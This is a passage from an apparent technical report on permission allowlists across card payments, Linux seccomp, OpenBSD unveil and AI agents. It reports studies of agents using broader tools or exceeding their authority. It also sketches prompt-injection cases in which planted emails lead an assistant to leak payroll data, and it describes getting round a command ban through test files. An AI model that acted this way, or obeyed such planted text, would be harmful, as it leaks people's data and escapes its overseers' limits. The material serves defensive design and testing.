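If agents choose excessive tools out of habit, training might change the habit, but ordinary safety training doesn't seem to be enough. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B became much safer, with its score on a standard test of harmful tasks falling from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its unnecessary use of broader tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's unnecessary use of broader tools fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing harmful requests therefore appears to be a different skill from choosing the smaller of two acceptable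 tools.

Telling the agent to prefer narrow tools and to retry before using broader ones helped somewhat, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. The researchers then trained models to choose between narrow and broader tools, first with examples of good decisions and then through practice in simulated tasks. The reward was highest for finishing with a narrow tool, and the penalty was largest for using a broader tool before trying any narrow one. The models could still use a broader tool after a reasonable effort with the narrow ones.

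After this training, Qwen3-8B used broader tools unnecessarily in 27.0% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. Its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection barely changed. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, still used broader tools unnecessarily in 39.7% of scenarios after training and lost about three points on tool selection. The training scenarios differed from the test scenarios but followed the same design, so the improvement may be smaller in other kinds of work.

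Tu and Tu trained a small model on tasks that ran real commands in a closed environment. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing things, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and making lasting changes. For a whole run, they took the highest score on each of the six, written **z**(run), and compared it with the amount the task needed, **z**(needed):

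excess = max(**z**(run) − **z**(needed), 0), calculated separately for each kind of authority.

An agent that only has to read a bug report and suggest a fix does not need authority to change files. If it edits one, the edit counts as excess authority under "changing things". The training lowered the agent's reward for such excess, including attempts that the environment blocked.

Across 2,896 runs on 500 tasks that the model had not practised, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The share in which the agent finished correctly and stayed within its authority rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The model also completed many more tasks, so the drop in excess authority was not simply a result of doing less.

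These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6% safe success while the other two reached about 86%, so the same method could produce a noticeably less careful agent. The test tasks also used the same kind of environment as the training tasks, even when the type of task was new.

Tu and Tu recommend using training alongside permission checks and isolated environments, not instead of them. At a rate of 0.79%, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day would exceed its authority about 79 times a day. Training can make those actions rarer, but permissions still limit how much harm any one of them can do.

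### Permissions that are harmful only together

The tests so far mostly cover one permission at a time, but some harms are possible only when an agent has several. For example, an agent can leak the company's payroll only if it can both read the payroll and send information outside the company.

Let R(L) be the set of outcomes an agent could bring about with the permissions in L. Testing permissions *a* and *b* separately covers R({*a*}) and R({*b*}), but misses any outcome in R({*a*, *b*}) that requires both permissions.

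Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Forty tools, about as many as the GitHub token in the earlier example provided, make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is quicker to record what each tool can take in and send out, then look for a path from an input to an output. The table does this for an imaginary office assistant.

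| Permission | Takes in private data | Takes in text from strangers | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payroll file | Yes | No | No |
| Read incoming email | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search the web | No | Yes | Yes, in the search terms |
| Invite people to meetings | No | No | Yes, in the invitation |

A stranger could exploit these permissions, although none of them looks very dangerous and the assistant can't make payments, delete anything or send an email. The stranger could email the assistant an instruction to look up the salaries and put them in a meeting invitation. The assistant would read the instruction with one tool, get the salaries with another and send them out with a third. If the invitation tool were removed, the salaries could still leak through web searches. Removing access to the payroll file while the assistant handles email would prevent both leaks, but the private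 messages in the inbox would still be at risk.

Luo and colleagues' score for reachable damage uses a map of this kind. Tu and Tu's measure of excess authority can miss such a path. Suppose a task requires an agent to read a password and, separately, to post a public notice. The task then requires access to both secrets and outside systems. If the agent posts the password in the notice, neither score exceeds its limit, so another check would have to catch the mistake.

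Permissions can also combine to allow something the list was meant to prevent. For example, a programming agent might be barred from running arbitrary commands but allowed to edit files and run the project's tests. It can then write a command into a test file and run the test. Each permission looks ordinary on the list, but together they give the agent something close to a shell.

The travel card audits show how misuse can involve two separate systems. Cardholders have to pay for personal charges on the card, so those charges alone should cost the government nothing. But if a cardholder also files an incorrect travel expense claim, the government can end up paying for the personal charge. DoD OIG found that 22 of 29 cardholders had received payments, worth $8,544 in total, that directly covered their personal use or may have done so indirectly. Officials replied that one person accounted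 for more than half of the money and that not all the improper payments were related to card misuse. The sums were small, but a test of the card alone would not have shown that the government could end up paying for personal charges through expense claims.

Dividing work between several agents helps only if they can't pass each other what the division was meant to keep separate. Suppose one agent reads the payroll and writes a monthly summary to a shared folder, while another emails files from that folder to clients. Neither agent can both read the payroll and email clients, but if the first puts the wrong file in the folder, the second may send it out. The tester should treat agents that can exchange files or messages as one agent with all their permissions combined, then check whether anything between them blocks harmful transfers.

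Companies use a similar division to prevent employee fraud, for example by having one person add new suppliers and another approve payments to them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same idea for computers in 1975, arguing that a mechanism that needs two separately held keys can survive a single accident or deception. The protection is weaker if one deception can fool both keyholders. Two AI agents built on the same model may respond the same way to the same planted instruction, so having one approve the other's work adds less protection than having a second person approve it.

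To test such a group, the tester can put an invented salary record where only the payroll agent can read it, then plant an instruction where only the email agent will see it. If the record arrives in the tester's outside mailbox, the separation has failed, even if each agent stayed within its own list.

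## Measuring how much legitimate work is blocked

Over-blocking is harder to observe than misuse. A tester can check for misuse by attempting a harmful action and seeing whether it goes through. But when an allowlist blocks a legitimate action, the work that would have followed never happens, and the person who wanted it may find another way or give up without telling anyone.

### Counting false denials

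The best time to measure over-blocking is before the list takes effect. In record-only mode, the software checks each action against the list and logs what it would have refused, but lets everything through. Linux's seccomp can do this for system calls. A company whose own server approves or declines card payments can approve a payment and log that it would have been declined under the new list. Because the work continues, the log also covers the later steps of each task, which a real refusal would have prevented. Any older limit should stay in force during the trial, since record-only mode doesn't block any actions.

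A reviewer then compares the refusals with the written scope. Reading all of them may take too long, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. Suppose an agent attempts 20,000 actions in a month and the list would have refused 2,000. The reviewer reads 200 of those and finds that 50, or 25%, were inside the scope. The list would therefore have blocked about 500 legitimate actions. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the margin of error is roughly

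2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which here is six percentage points, so the true number is probably between 380 and 620.

The reviewer also has to sample the permitted actions to calculate what share of legitimate actions the list blocks. If 17,500 of the 18,000 permitted actions were legitimate, the agent attempted 18,000 legitimate actions in all, and the list would have blocked 500 of them, or 2.8%.

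Even a 2.8% refusal rate can interrupt a large share of tasks. If a task takes 20 actions and each action independently has that chance of being refused, 43% of tasks will have at least one refusal. The share may be much lower, because refusals often fall on the same few kinds of task. To find the actual share, the reviewer can follow each affected task to its end and record whether the agent finished as planned, finished another way or gave up. Counting tasks also avoids treating repeated attempts as separate losses, since a shopper who tries a declined card three times has lost only one purchase.

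Record-only mode misses legitimate work that doesn't come up during the trial, such as an annual purchase. The reviewer should keep sampling refusals after the list takes effect, but by then people have started to adapt to it.

Jerry Zimmerman, an executive at a company that takes bets on greyhound races, described in the Global Symposium on Racing & Gaming's *ADW Issues* (2014) how the acceptance rate for credit cards rises without any bank changing its policy. Customers whose cards don't work stop presenting them and find another way to pay.

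For example, suppose 100 customers each try a card once, and the banks accept half of the cards. The next month, the 50 customers with working cards pay again, and 10 new customers try, five of them successfully. That month's acceptance rate is 55 out of 60, or 92%, but only half of the 110 customers can pay by card.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected that anyone an allowlist wrongly refused would soon complain. People are less likely to complain if they can easily get around the refusal, or if they can't tell what caused it or whom to ask.

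### Legal gambling in New Jersey

In a well-documented case of over-blocking, banks used a blocklist of merchant codes to block online gambling payments in New Jersey. The Defense Department also used a blocklist for its travel cards.

In 2006, Congress passed a law against payments for unlawful online gambling. The Federal Reserve and Treasury's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008) required banks and card networks to have procedures "reasonably designed" to block these payments, and the regulators expected most card companies to use merchant codes. Neither the law nor the rule listed which bets were unlawful, since that depended on other federal laws and on state law.

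Congress had foreseen over-blocking. It required the regulators to ensure that their rule didn't block gambling the law exempted, which included some bets made entirely within one state. The regulators said that nothing in the rule required banks to refuse such bets, but that they had no power to make a bank accept them. Some commenters on the draft wanted a separate merchant code for lawful gambling, but the regulators left that decision to the card networks.

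The rule protected a bank from liability if it refused a payment that it reasonably believed was for unlawful gambling, and did not penalize it for refusing a lawful one, so refusal was the safer choice. Code 7995 covered both lawful and unlawful gambling. In *Re: Regulation GG*, a discussion on a website for bank compliance staff, one contributor told card issuers to block 7995 on all their cards, because deciding card by card would be cumbersome and lead to mistakes.

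New Jersey's licensed casinos began taking online bets from people inside the state in November 2013. According to AP's *Firm: Tough for bettors to fund online accounts*, published the following spring, a state official said MasterCard had approved 73% of attempted payments since the launch and Visa 44%. American Express and Discover approved none. CAMS, which routed payments for three of the casinos, had between 42% and 46% of them accepted. One gambler tried a Visa card on three sites, and it never worked.

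An early 2015 article, GGB News' *New Jersey Reports on One Year of Online Gaming*, gives the same two percentages the other way round, with Visa at 73% and MasterCard at 44%. It attributes them to the state's report on the first year and notes that they reverse earlier accounts. The AP version is more likely to be right. GGB News had itself printed the figures in AP's order in *Payment Processing Continue to Hamper New Jersey Online Gambling*, and in December 2014 Card Player's *GRAPH: New Jersey Online Gaming Revenues Disappoint Greatly In Year One* put Visa below 50% and MasterCard at roughly 70%. It is also unlikely that the two networks' percentages swapped exactly within a year.

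Not all of the refusals were mistakes. Banks decline some payments of every kind, for example when a customer has reached a credit limit, although Card Player described even MasterCard's 70% approval rate as well below the industry's norm. Some banks may also not have wanted their customers to gamble on credit, since the bank would have to collect the debt. Refusing to pay for a lawful bet was over-blocking if the bank meant only to obey federal law, but not if it meant to avoid gambling payments altogether.

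The number of refused payments also differs from the number of people who couldn't play. CAMS told AP that 60% of those whose cards failed had paid by bank transfer. If 44 of every 100 players paid by card, about 34 of the other 56 paid by bank transfer, which left about 22 to find another method or give up.

These figures leave out people who never tried a card, whether by choice or because they couldn't log on. One poker player told AP that he had "abandoned trying to use credit cards from the get-go" after hearing that the major banks weren't taking part. In early 2014, analysts quoted in GGB News' *First Jersey iGaming Revenue Report Issued* estimated that roughly half of eligible players hadn't been able to log on because of problems with payments or with the software that checked whether they were in the state.

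### What a separate code changed

In April 2015, the card networks introduced separate codes for legal online gambling. Las Vegas Business Press' *Banks remain wary of approving credit card use for Internet gaming* lists 7800 for state-run lotteries, 7801 for casino games and 7802 for horse and dog racing. Code 7995 was to remain in use for unregulated online gambling. With separate codes, a bank could approve a card payment for a bet at a licensed New Jersey casino and still refuse one at an illegal foreign site.

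A month later, a payment processor's executive told the Associated Press that Visa's acceptance rate was about 50%, up from between 18% and 22% at the start. *Slow start, gradual improvement for U.S. Internet gaming* (Parry, 2015) reports this and adds that the Golden Nugget casino also saw about half of attempts with Visa cards succeed.

Most of that rise probably came before the new code. The state put Visa at 44% in the first months, so by its figures the later gain was only about six percentage points. The processor's much lower starting figure may cover different customers or only the earliest days. Some of the increase could also have come from customers who stopped using cards that didn't work.

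By 2018, there was little sign of further progress. PYMNTS's *NJ Online Gaming Payments Rollout Shows Mixed Results* (2018) quotes a trade publication's estimate that banks had declined more than 75% of card payments at the launch and were still declining nearly 50%. Yaspa's *Credit cards are almost gone from US betting* gives the most recent figure, that US banks decline between 30% and 50% of card deposits. Yaspa sells a payment method that competes with cards, and its figure covers the whole country, not just New Jersey.

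| Period | Visa approved | MasterCard approved | All cards approved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2013 | 18–22% | – | Under 25% | Parry; PYMNTS |
| First months, to spring 2014 | 44% | 73% | 42–46% at three casinos | AP |
| December 2014 | Under 50% | About 70% | – | Card Player |
| May 2015, after the new code | About 50% | – | – | Parry |
| 2018 | – | – | About 50% | PYMNTS |
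| 2026, whole US | – | – | 50–70% | Yaspa |

The new code gave banks better information, but many didn't act on it. Wells Fargo told Las Vegas Business Press that it would keep blocking online casinos, racetracks and lotteries while it assessed the codes. The head of CAMS said these payments brought in too little revenue for banks to start accepting them. New Jersey's whole online market was worth only about $123 million in 2014. Under the cost rule described earlier, a bank will refuse the category if it loses little by refusing lawful bets and fears a federal penalty for accepting unlawful ones.

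*Card Schemes And Issuers Grapple With U.S. Sports Betting Dilemma* (Perrotta, August 2018) still listed Bank of America, Capital One, Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and American Express among the issuers that generally didn't allow online gambling. Chase had made one exception that March, for online bets on horse races. These bets had their own category code, so Chase could accept them without also accepting casino games.

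Bets on other sports, which New Jersey had just legalized, shared code 7801 with casino games, so a bank that wanted to accept sports bets but refuse roulette would have needed another new code. Anyone who finds over-blocking should ask the issuers whether they would treat a new category differently before requesting one.

The casinos had more success with the location software, which they and their suppliers could improve. At first it often rejected players near the state's borders, but after a year the state put the software's success rate at 98%.

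### A health card refused at a medical facility

A refusal can be hard to correct if nobody involved controls both the category label and the allowlist. In 2018, a man's health benefits card failed at a medical facility. The card drew on a flexible spending arrangement, an employer's plan that pays medical costs from untaxed wages. An email gave the reason: "This is not an IRS qualified merchant based on its merchant code." The man contacted his senator, who asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, why it didn't recognize the facility.

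The IRS (2018) replied that it had no control over the code. Its rules require plans to limit these cards to medical providers, identified by merchant code, but it wrote that "the provider and the debit card issuer" determine the codes. It suggested that the man ask his health plan about other ways to get his money back, such as sending in a claim with supporting documents.

The letter probably names the wrong bank. The facility's bank assigns the code, and the card issuer only reads it. If the man had asked the issuer to correct the code, the issuer could have changed its own list but not the facility's code.

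The facility could ask its bank for a medical code, which would fix the problem for every patient with such a card. But the patient bears most of the inconvenience, so the facility may not know about the problem or have much reason to act. The plan could instead permit the code the facility already has, but the plan's cards would then also work at every other business with that code, which might break the IRS rules.

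According to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Information Letter Addresses Substantiation Requirements for Debit Card Programs*, a provider without a medical code can also take the cards by using an approved system that checks whether each item is an eligible medical expense. The IRS letter doesn't mention this option.

The refusal email mentioned the IRS, so the man spent his effort on an agency that couldn't change the code. A more useful message would have given the code, explained that the facility's bank had assigned it, and told him how to claim the money in the meantime. Whoever runs a list can test its refusal messages by triggering a refusal and asking someone unfamiliar with the system to get it corrected using only the message.

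### Containers that could not start threads

A list can also start to block legitimate work when the software it restricts changes, as happened in 2021 to many programs running in Docker containers.

Most Linux programs rely on the C library, a shared collection of basic functions that makes system calls for them. These include the calls that start threads, which let a program do several things at once. The most common C library, glibc, used to start threads with the system call `clone`. Version 2.34 began trying a newer call, `clone3`, first. Docker's default filter had no rule for `clone3`, so it refused the call.

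The refusal need not have caused any trouble. The library's developers knew that older kernels don't have `clone3`, so they wrote a fallback. What happened next depended on the error code that came back:

- `ENOSYS` means that the system call doesn't exist. The library then used `clone`, and the program carried on.
- `EPERM` means that the caller lacks permission. The library treated this as a fatal error, so the program couldn't start the thread.

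Both codes block `clone3` equally well, so choosing `ENOSYS` would have cost nothing in security. Docker's filter returned `EPERM`.

The error code came from a rule in runc, the program that sets up containers for Docker. Sarai (2021) explains the rule in *Re: RFC: Disable clone3 for glibc 2.34*. The kernel's developers number system calls roughly in the order they add them. If a call's number was higher than any in the filter, runc returned `ENOSYS`, on the assumption that the filter's author didn't know about the call. If a missing call had a lower number, runc returned `EPERM`, on the assumption that the author had left it out on purpose.

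The assumption fails if someone adds a rule for one new call but overlooks a slightly older one. Docker's filter had this problem, although Sarai, who worked on runc, didn't think it did. Another developer in the discussion argued that a filter should return `ENOSYS` unless its author had asked for something else. Sarai agreed that this would have been the better design, but existing filters relied on `EPERM`, and changing the default could have broken those too.

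The error messages gave people little sign that the filter was the cause. In Pagure's *clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*, a bug report, a program that keeps the computer's clock accurate reported only that it had failed to create a thread. The number of the blocked call, 435, appeared in a separate log on the host machine. AkihiroSuda's *clone3-workaround* shows a software installer reporting that it couldn't find a website's address. The thread meant to look up the address had never started. A count of complaints about the filter would have missed this report, because it looked like a network fault.

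Docker's seccomp filter allowed `clone` only with certain options, because others could weaken the container's isolation. The newer `clone3` call keeps its options in a block of memory that seccomp can't read, so Docker's developers couldn't simply permit it. As they explain in GitHub's *seccomp: add support for "clone3" syscall in default policy*, they made the filter return `ENOSYS` for `clone3` instead. Programs then fell back to `clone`, whose options the filter could check. The developers had to take some care with this change because `ENOSYS` has a different number on some processors.

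Recording the programs' calls before the update wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the old library didn't use `clone3`. The operator has to repeat the record-only trial with each new version of the software before putting it into service.

Error messages matter for AI agents too, since some switch to more powerful tools after a narrow one fails. If an agent gets the same vague error for a blocked tool as for a broken connection, it has no basis for choosing whether to retry, use another permitted tool or ask the user. The refusal message should specify which of these to do.

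### When people switch the limit off

During the `clone3` trouble, some users got their containers working by running them in Docker without a system call filter. Others used Docker's "privileged" mode, which also removes many other protections. Both workarounds unblocked dozens of system calls, when the programs had needed only one more, or just a different error code.

AI programming agents create a similar temptation when they ask the user to approve many actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

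Anthropic also tested how carefully people read the prompts before approving them. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen at least 50 prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the decline during the session suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less useful. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of over-blocking, and a reviewer should instead judge a sample of approved actions against the written scope.

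Many users had stopped answering the prompts. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips them. About half of command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

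Developers sometimes turn off the prompts for reasons other than over-blocking. For example, a developer might reasonably do so inside an isolated test machine that holds nothing valuable. But Anthropic reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, changed its settings because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks completely.

A stricter list can therefore leave people less protected overall. Let *e* be the share of harmful actions that a list permits, and *q* the share of sessions in which people switch it off. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the share that can go through is

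(1 − *q*) × *e* + *q*.

Suppose a strict list permits 10% of harmful actions but annoys people enough that they turn it off in 25% of sessions. Overall, 32.5% of harmful actions can go through. A looser list permits 20%, but people turn it off in only 5% of sessions, so 24% can go through overall. The looser list therefore blocks more harmful actions in use, although the strict one would score better if the lists were tested alone.

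Whoever maintains the allowlist should therefore count exceptions and bypasses along with refusals. If several people have added the same broad rule, they have probably run into the same missing entry, and adding that entry to the list lets them remove the rule. Each exception also needs an end date, because fixing the list doesn't cancel the exception. Anyone who had set Docker to run a container without a filter in 2021 still had no filter after the fix, unless they changed the setting back.

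## Adding limits on items, amounts, arguments and order

When a permitted category covers too much, the person in charge can keep it and add conditions. For example, the courier's card could work only at grocery shops and only for purchases under $60. In the earlier notation, a condition *q* reduces the permitted set P to

P′ = { a in A : c(a) is in L and q(a) is true }.

Every action in P′ is also in P, so a condition can reduce excess permission but can't unblock anything on its own. A badly chosen condition blocks more legitimate work. Conditions can still reduce over-blocking indirectly, because a category too risky to permit outright may be acceptable with a condition.

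Each condition needs information that the category label doesn't contain.

| Condition | What the checker needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The contents of the basket and a list of acceptable goods | The shop's till, and whoever maintains the list |
| Amount | The price charged and the price expected | The payment message, and the person who set the task |
| Argument | The details of the request, such as a recipient or file name, and the acceptable values | The agent's request, and the person who set the task or wrote the program |
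| Order | The actions so far and the permitted sequences | The system that carries out the actions, and the program's code |

### Checking each item at the till

In 2003 the IRS approved cards for employers' health spending plans, like the one that failed at a medical facility in 2018. The cards worked only at merchants with health-related category codes. Pharmacies had such a code, but the IRS's *Notice 2007-2* (2007) acknowledges that many of them also sold a significant number of non-medical goods. Supermarkets sold medicine, but the cards didn't work there because their code wasn't health-related.

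The IRS's *Bulletin No. 2006-31* (2006) describes an inventory information approval system, which checks the items themselves. In its example, an employee with $100 available in the plan goes to a participating shop that has no health-related code. The basket contains $20.75 of aspirin, antacid and cold medicine and $50 of other goods.

1. The shop's system looks up each item's stock number on a list of eligible medical goods.
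2. It adds up the prices of the items that match, which come to $20.75.
3. The payment system compares this total with the money available in the plan and approves $20.75.
4. The shop asks the employee to pay the other $50 some other way.

With merchant codes alone, a supermarket couldn't have charged even the aspirin to the card, but a pharmacy could have charged the whole $70.75. The plan would then have had to ask for a receipt and recover the $50, a process known as "pay and chase".

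The item check therefore reduced both kinds of error. It kept non-medical goods off the card at pharmacies, and it made supermarkets safe enough to permit. The *IIAS vs 90% Comparison* from SIGIS, the industry body that sets the standards for these checks, lists convenience stores and service stations among the merchants that can take part.

SIGIS supplies the list of eligible products. The shop has to mark those products in its stock records, recognize health cards by their numbers, and add the medical total to the payment request. The card issuer reads that total and approves or declines the request.

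The issuer still relies on the shop to report what was in the basket. A dishonest shop could count sweets as aspirin, much as it could claim a false merchant code. To make this easier to detect, the shop must keep the details of each approved sale for five years in case of an IRS audit. The IRS requires evidence of an expense from an independent third party and doesn't accept the employee's own word.

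The item check also can't verify who will take the aspirin. The employee promises to use the card only for their own medical costs and those of their spouse and dependents, but a packet bought for a neighbour looks the same at the till.

### The 90% rule

The IRS gave supermarkets until the end of 2007 to install the check. *Notice 2008-104* (Caden, 2008) extended the deadline for pharmacies from the end of 2008 to June 30, 2009. After that, a pharmacy could accept the cards only if it checked items or had earned at least 90% of its gross receipts in the previous tax year from medical goods. The 90% test applied to each shop in a chain separately.

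The exception mattered because the technology was expensive for small businesses. Drug Store News' *IRS gives mom-and-pop pharmacies more time to prepare for FSA cards* (2008) quotes the head of the National Community Pharmacists Association, who put the cost of a suitable till system at $8,000 to $30,000. Kuhn (2007), in *Independent Community Pharmacy Perspective on NPI Readiness*, counted 24,500 single-store pharmacies in the US. Equipping all of them would have cost $196 million to $735 million. But prescriptions made up 92% of independent pharmacies' sales, so a typical one could qualify for the exception and avoid buying a system.

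The 90% rule measures how well a category fits by the share of a shop's sales that are medical. If the share is high enough, the rule lets the merchant code replace a check on each item. Testing each shop separately makes sense, because two pharmacies with the same code can sell very different mixtures of goods.

The measure can still overstate the fit, because a pharmacy's receipts include money from insurers. Suppose a shop takes $1 million a year, of which $920,000 is for prescriptions and $80,000 is for non-medical goods. It passes the test with 92%. But if insurers pay $800,000 of the prescription bill, customers spend only $120,000 on prescriptions, and 40% of what they pay is for non-medical goods. On a card that pays the customer's share, non-medical goods could therefore make up far more than the 8% of spending that the test counts.

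The IRS therefore kept a second check at these shops. According to Caden's notice, the employer must treat most charges as provisional until an independent record, such as a receipt, shows what the employee bought.

One exception uses the amount to infer what was bought. Many US health plans charge patients a fixed copayment for each prescription, which in the IRS's example is $5 for generic drugs and $10 for others. A pharmacy charge of $45 needs no receipt because it equals the copayments for three prescriptions of each kind. A charge of $27 needs a receipt because no combination of copayments adds up to it, and so does a charge of $60 because it exceeds the limit of five times the highest copayment.

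This check needs only the price and the plan's list of copayments, which the employer has to verify independently. It is simple to run, but the wrong purchases can easily pass. For example, a $10 bottle of shampoo from a pharmacy that qualifies under the 90% rule would pass as a prescription.

The 90% rule spared pharmacies the cost of new tills, but plan administrators had to collect and store receipts, so some refused these pharmacies altogether. Drug Topics' *Independent pharmacies hammered by FSA 90-percent rule* describes a hospital system in North Carolina whose mail-order pharmacy sold only prescription drugs. The administrator of its employees' plan still refused the pharmacy's card sales, so the hospital system decided to install the item check there too.

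In July 2009, the pharmacists' association complained that cards consistently failed even at members that had met the new requirements, as Drug Store News' *NCPA* (2009) reports. The association was lobbying for its members and didn't say how many cards were refused. But the administrators had a clear reason to refuse them, because they bore the cost of the paperwork and the IRS didn't require them to accept the 90% rule.

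### Numbers and file names in system calls

A seccomp filter can check an argument that is a plain number. For example, a program calls `socket` to communicate with another program, and one argument is a number for the type of connection. A filter can allow the number for connections within the same machine and refuse the one for internet connections. The program's author has to know which types the program needs.

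Seccomp doesn't check file names, because a program could swap in a different one after the check but before the kernel uses the name. To prevent this, the check has to use the same copy of the name that the kernel uses to open the file. OpenBSD does this with `unveil`, which restricts a program's file access inside the kernel. A program calls `unveil` with a file or folder and states whether it needs to read, write, create or execute what is there. After the first call, the program can no longer reach the rest of the file system. It can then lock the list of allowed files and folders so that an attacker who takes over the program can't add to it.

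`unveil` adds limits on particular files, which `pledge`'s groups lack. If `cat` unveils only the file named in the user's command, an attacker who takes over `cat` can't read the user's other files. The programmer has to make sure the program reads the file's name before it locks the list of allowed files. A text editor that lets people open new files as they work would need a much wider list, perhaps the user's whole home folder.

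### Which system call may follow which

A plain seccomp list permits its calls in any order, so an attacker can combine calls that the program uses for unrelated jobs. *SFIP* (Canella, Dorn and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that also checks the order.

Their compiler analyzes the program's source code to find which system calls can directly follow each other. It records this in a table M with a row and a column for every system call, where M[*i*][*j*] is 1 if call *j* may come directly after call *i* and 0 otherwise. The kernel stores the program's last call and, when the program makes a new one, checks the table entry for that pair. If the entry is 0, the kernel ends the program.

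SFIP also checks where in the program each system call comes from. The web server Nginx contains 318 places that can make a system call. Without the check, an attacker who controls the program can use any of them to make any call. The check limits each call to about three of these places on average. It also stops shellcode, which is code that an attacker adds while the program is running, because shellcode's calls don't come from a recorded place.

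For Nginx, an equivalent plain list would permit 108 calls in any order. SFIP allowed an average of about 66 calls to follow any given one. Across six programs or collections of programs, SFIP permitted 38.6% fewer pairs of consecutive calls than plain lists.

The researchers tried an attack on BusyBox, a collection of small utilities. A flaw let them take over its program for displaying network addresses, and the attack then called `execve` to open a command shell. The call came from a permitted place in the code, but the program's last call had been `socket`, and the table didn't allow `execve` directly after `socket`. The kernel ended the program before the shell could start.

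SFIP slowed Nginx only slightly, from 24.96 to 25.34 seconds for 100,000 requests. Compiling Nginx with SFIP took much longer, about 227 seconds instead of 8, but a developer has to do this only once for each release.

An attacker who knows the table can add harmless calls to reach the one they want. Canella and colleagues argue that this is difficult, because the extra calls must also come from permitted places. The prototype also needs a modified kernel. It can't handle signals, which can interrupt a program at almost any point. This matters because a legitimate sequence of calls that is missing from the table shuts the program down.

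Order matters for AI agents too. In the earlier payroll example, a rule that refused outgoing messages directly after a salary lookup would stop the simplest leak. But if the agent read a calendar between the two steps, the rule would let the message through, because it checks only the last action. To block the leak, the checker has to record any salary lookup and refuse outgoing messages for the rest of the session. This would also block harmless messages, so it works best if the agent handles salaries in separate sessions.

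### Rules on a tool's arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) presents software that checks each tool call an AI agent makes against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and lists conditions on the arguments. A rule can also specify whether to end the session, ask the user, or send the agent an explanation after a refusal. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

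Here is a rule in Progent's notation for an agent that pays an office's stationery bills:

```
allow send_payment when { recipient == "NS-4417" and amount <= 200 },
fallback return "Only payments of up to $200 to account NS-4417 are allowed."
```

Account NS-4417 belongs to the stationer, whose October invoice is for $120. If this is the only rule for the payment tool, it has these effects:

| Payment the agent requests | Result | Inside the intended scope? |
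|---|---|---|
| $120 to the stationer for October's invoice | Allowed | Yes |
| $120 to a stranger's account | Blocked | No |
| $900 to the stationer | Blocked | No |
| $199 to the stationer for the same invoice | Allowed | No |
| A second $120 for the same invoice | Allowed | No |
| $120 to the stationer, with a customer's address in the message field | Allowed | No |
| $210 to the stationer after a price rise that the office has accepted | Blocked | Yes |

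Some of these mistakes are easy to block. Requiring an amount of exactly $120 would block the $199 payment, and a condition on the message field would block the leaked address. The duplicate payment is harder to block because it is identical to the correct one, so the checker has to record the first payment or remove the rule that allowed it once the payment is made.

Someone also has to supply the account number and the amount. In Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so at first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack. The model then proposes permission to read emails, look up Slack details and post on Slack.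 When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model limits the posts to that name.

Planted text could influence these changes, so Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one. It uses an SMT solver, a program that can work out whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new ones allow, Progent applies the change automatically only if

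A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. In the example, one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects the addition and Progent prompts for approval.

A change that only narrows the rules can still be harmful. Suppose the user has approved posting to anyone on Slack, and an attacker controls the page where the agent looks up the recipient's name. The model could then limit posts to the attacker's name. The solver would accept the change because the old rules already allowed the agent to post to the attacker. Progent guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval, but this guarantee doesn't cover mistakes within permissions someone has already approved.

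*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related objection that the system's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. It also warns that planted text could lead an update to loosen the limits. The solver check now prevents this from happening without asking the user, but a user who approves every request would lose that protection.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every request for wider permissions approved automatically. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. Since nobody refused any wider permissions, these reductions came from the rules the language model wrote. The rules based on the user's request alone had already reduced the share of successful attacks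 on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

About 6% of the changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a user who wanted to check them would have had few questions to answer. But the main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules, so other models may do better or worse.

Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permitted calls. For example, an attacker might persuade a shopping agent to choose their product over an equally acceptable one. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user, so a planted instruction could still produce a false summary.

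### Payment limits for AI agents

Several companies now offer payment methods designed for AI agents. Their limits cover more than the kind of merchant.

Ramp, a provider of company cards, creates a new card number for each purchase. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the number works at one merchant, up to the amount the agent requested. It expires after the first authorization or 12 hours, whichever comes first. The company also sets a budget, called a fund, that the agent can't exceed.

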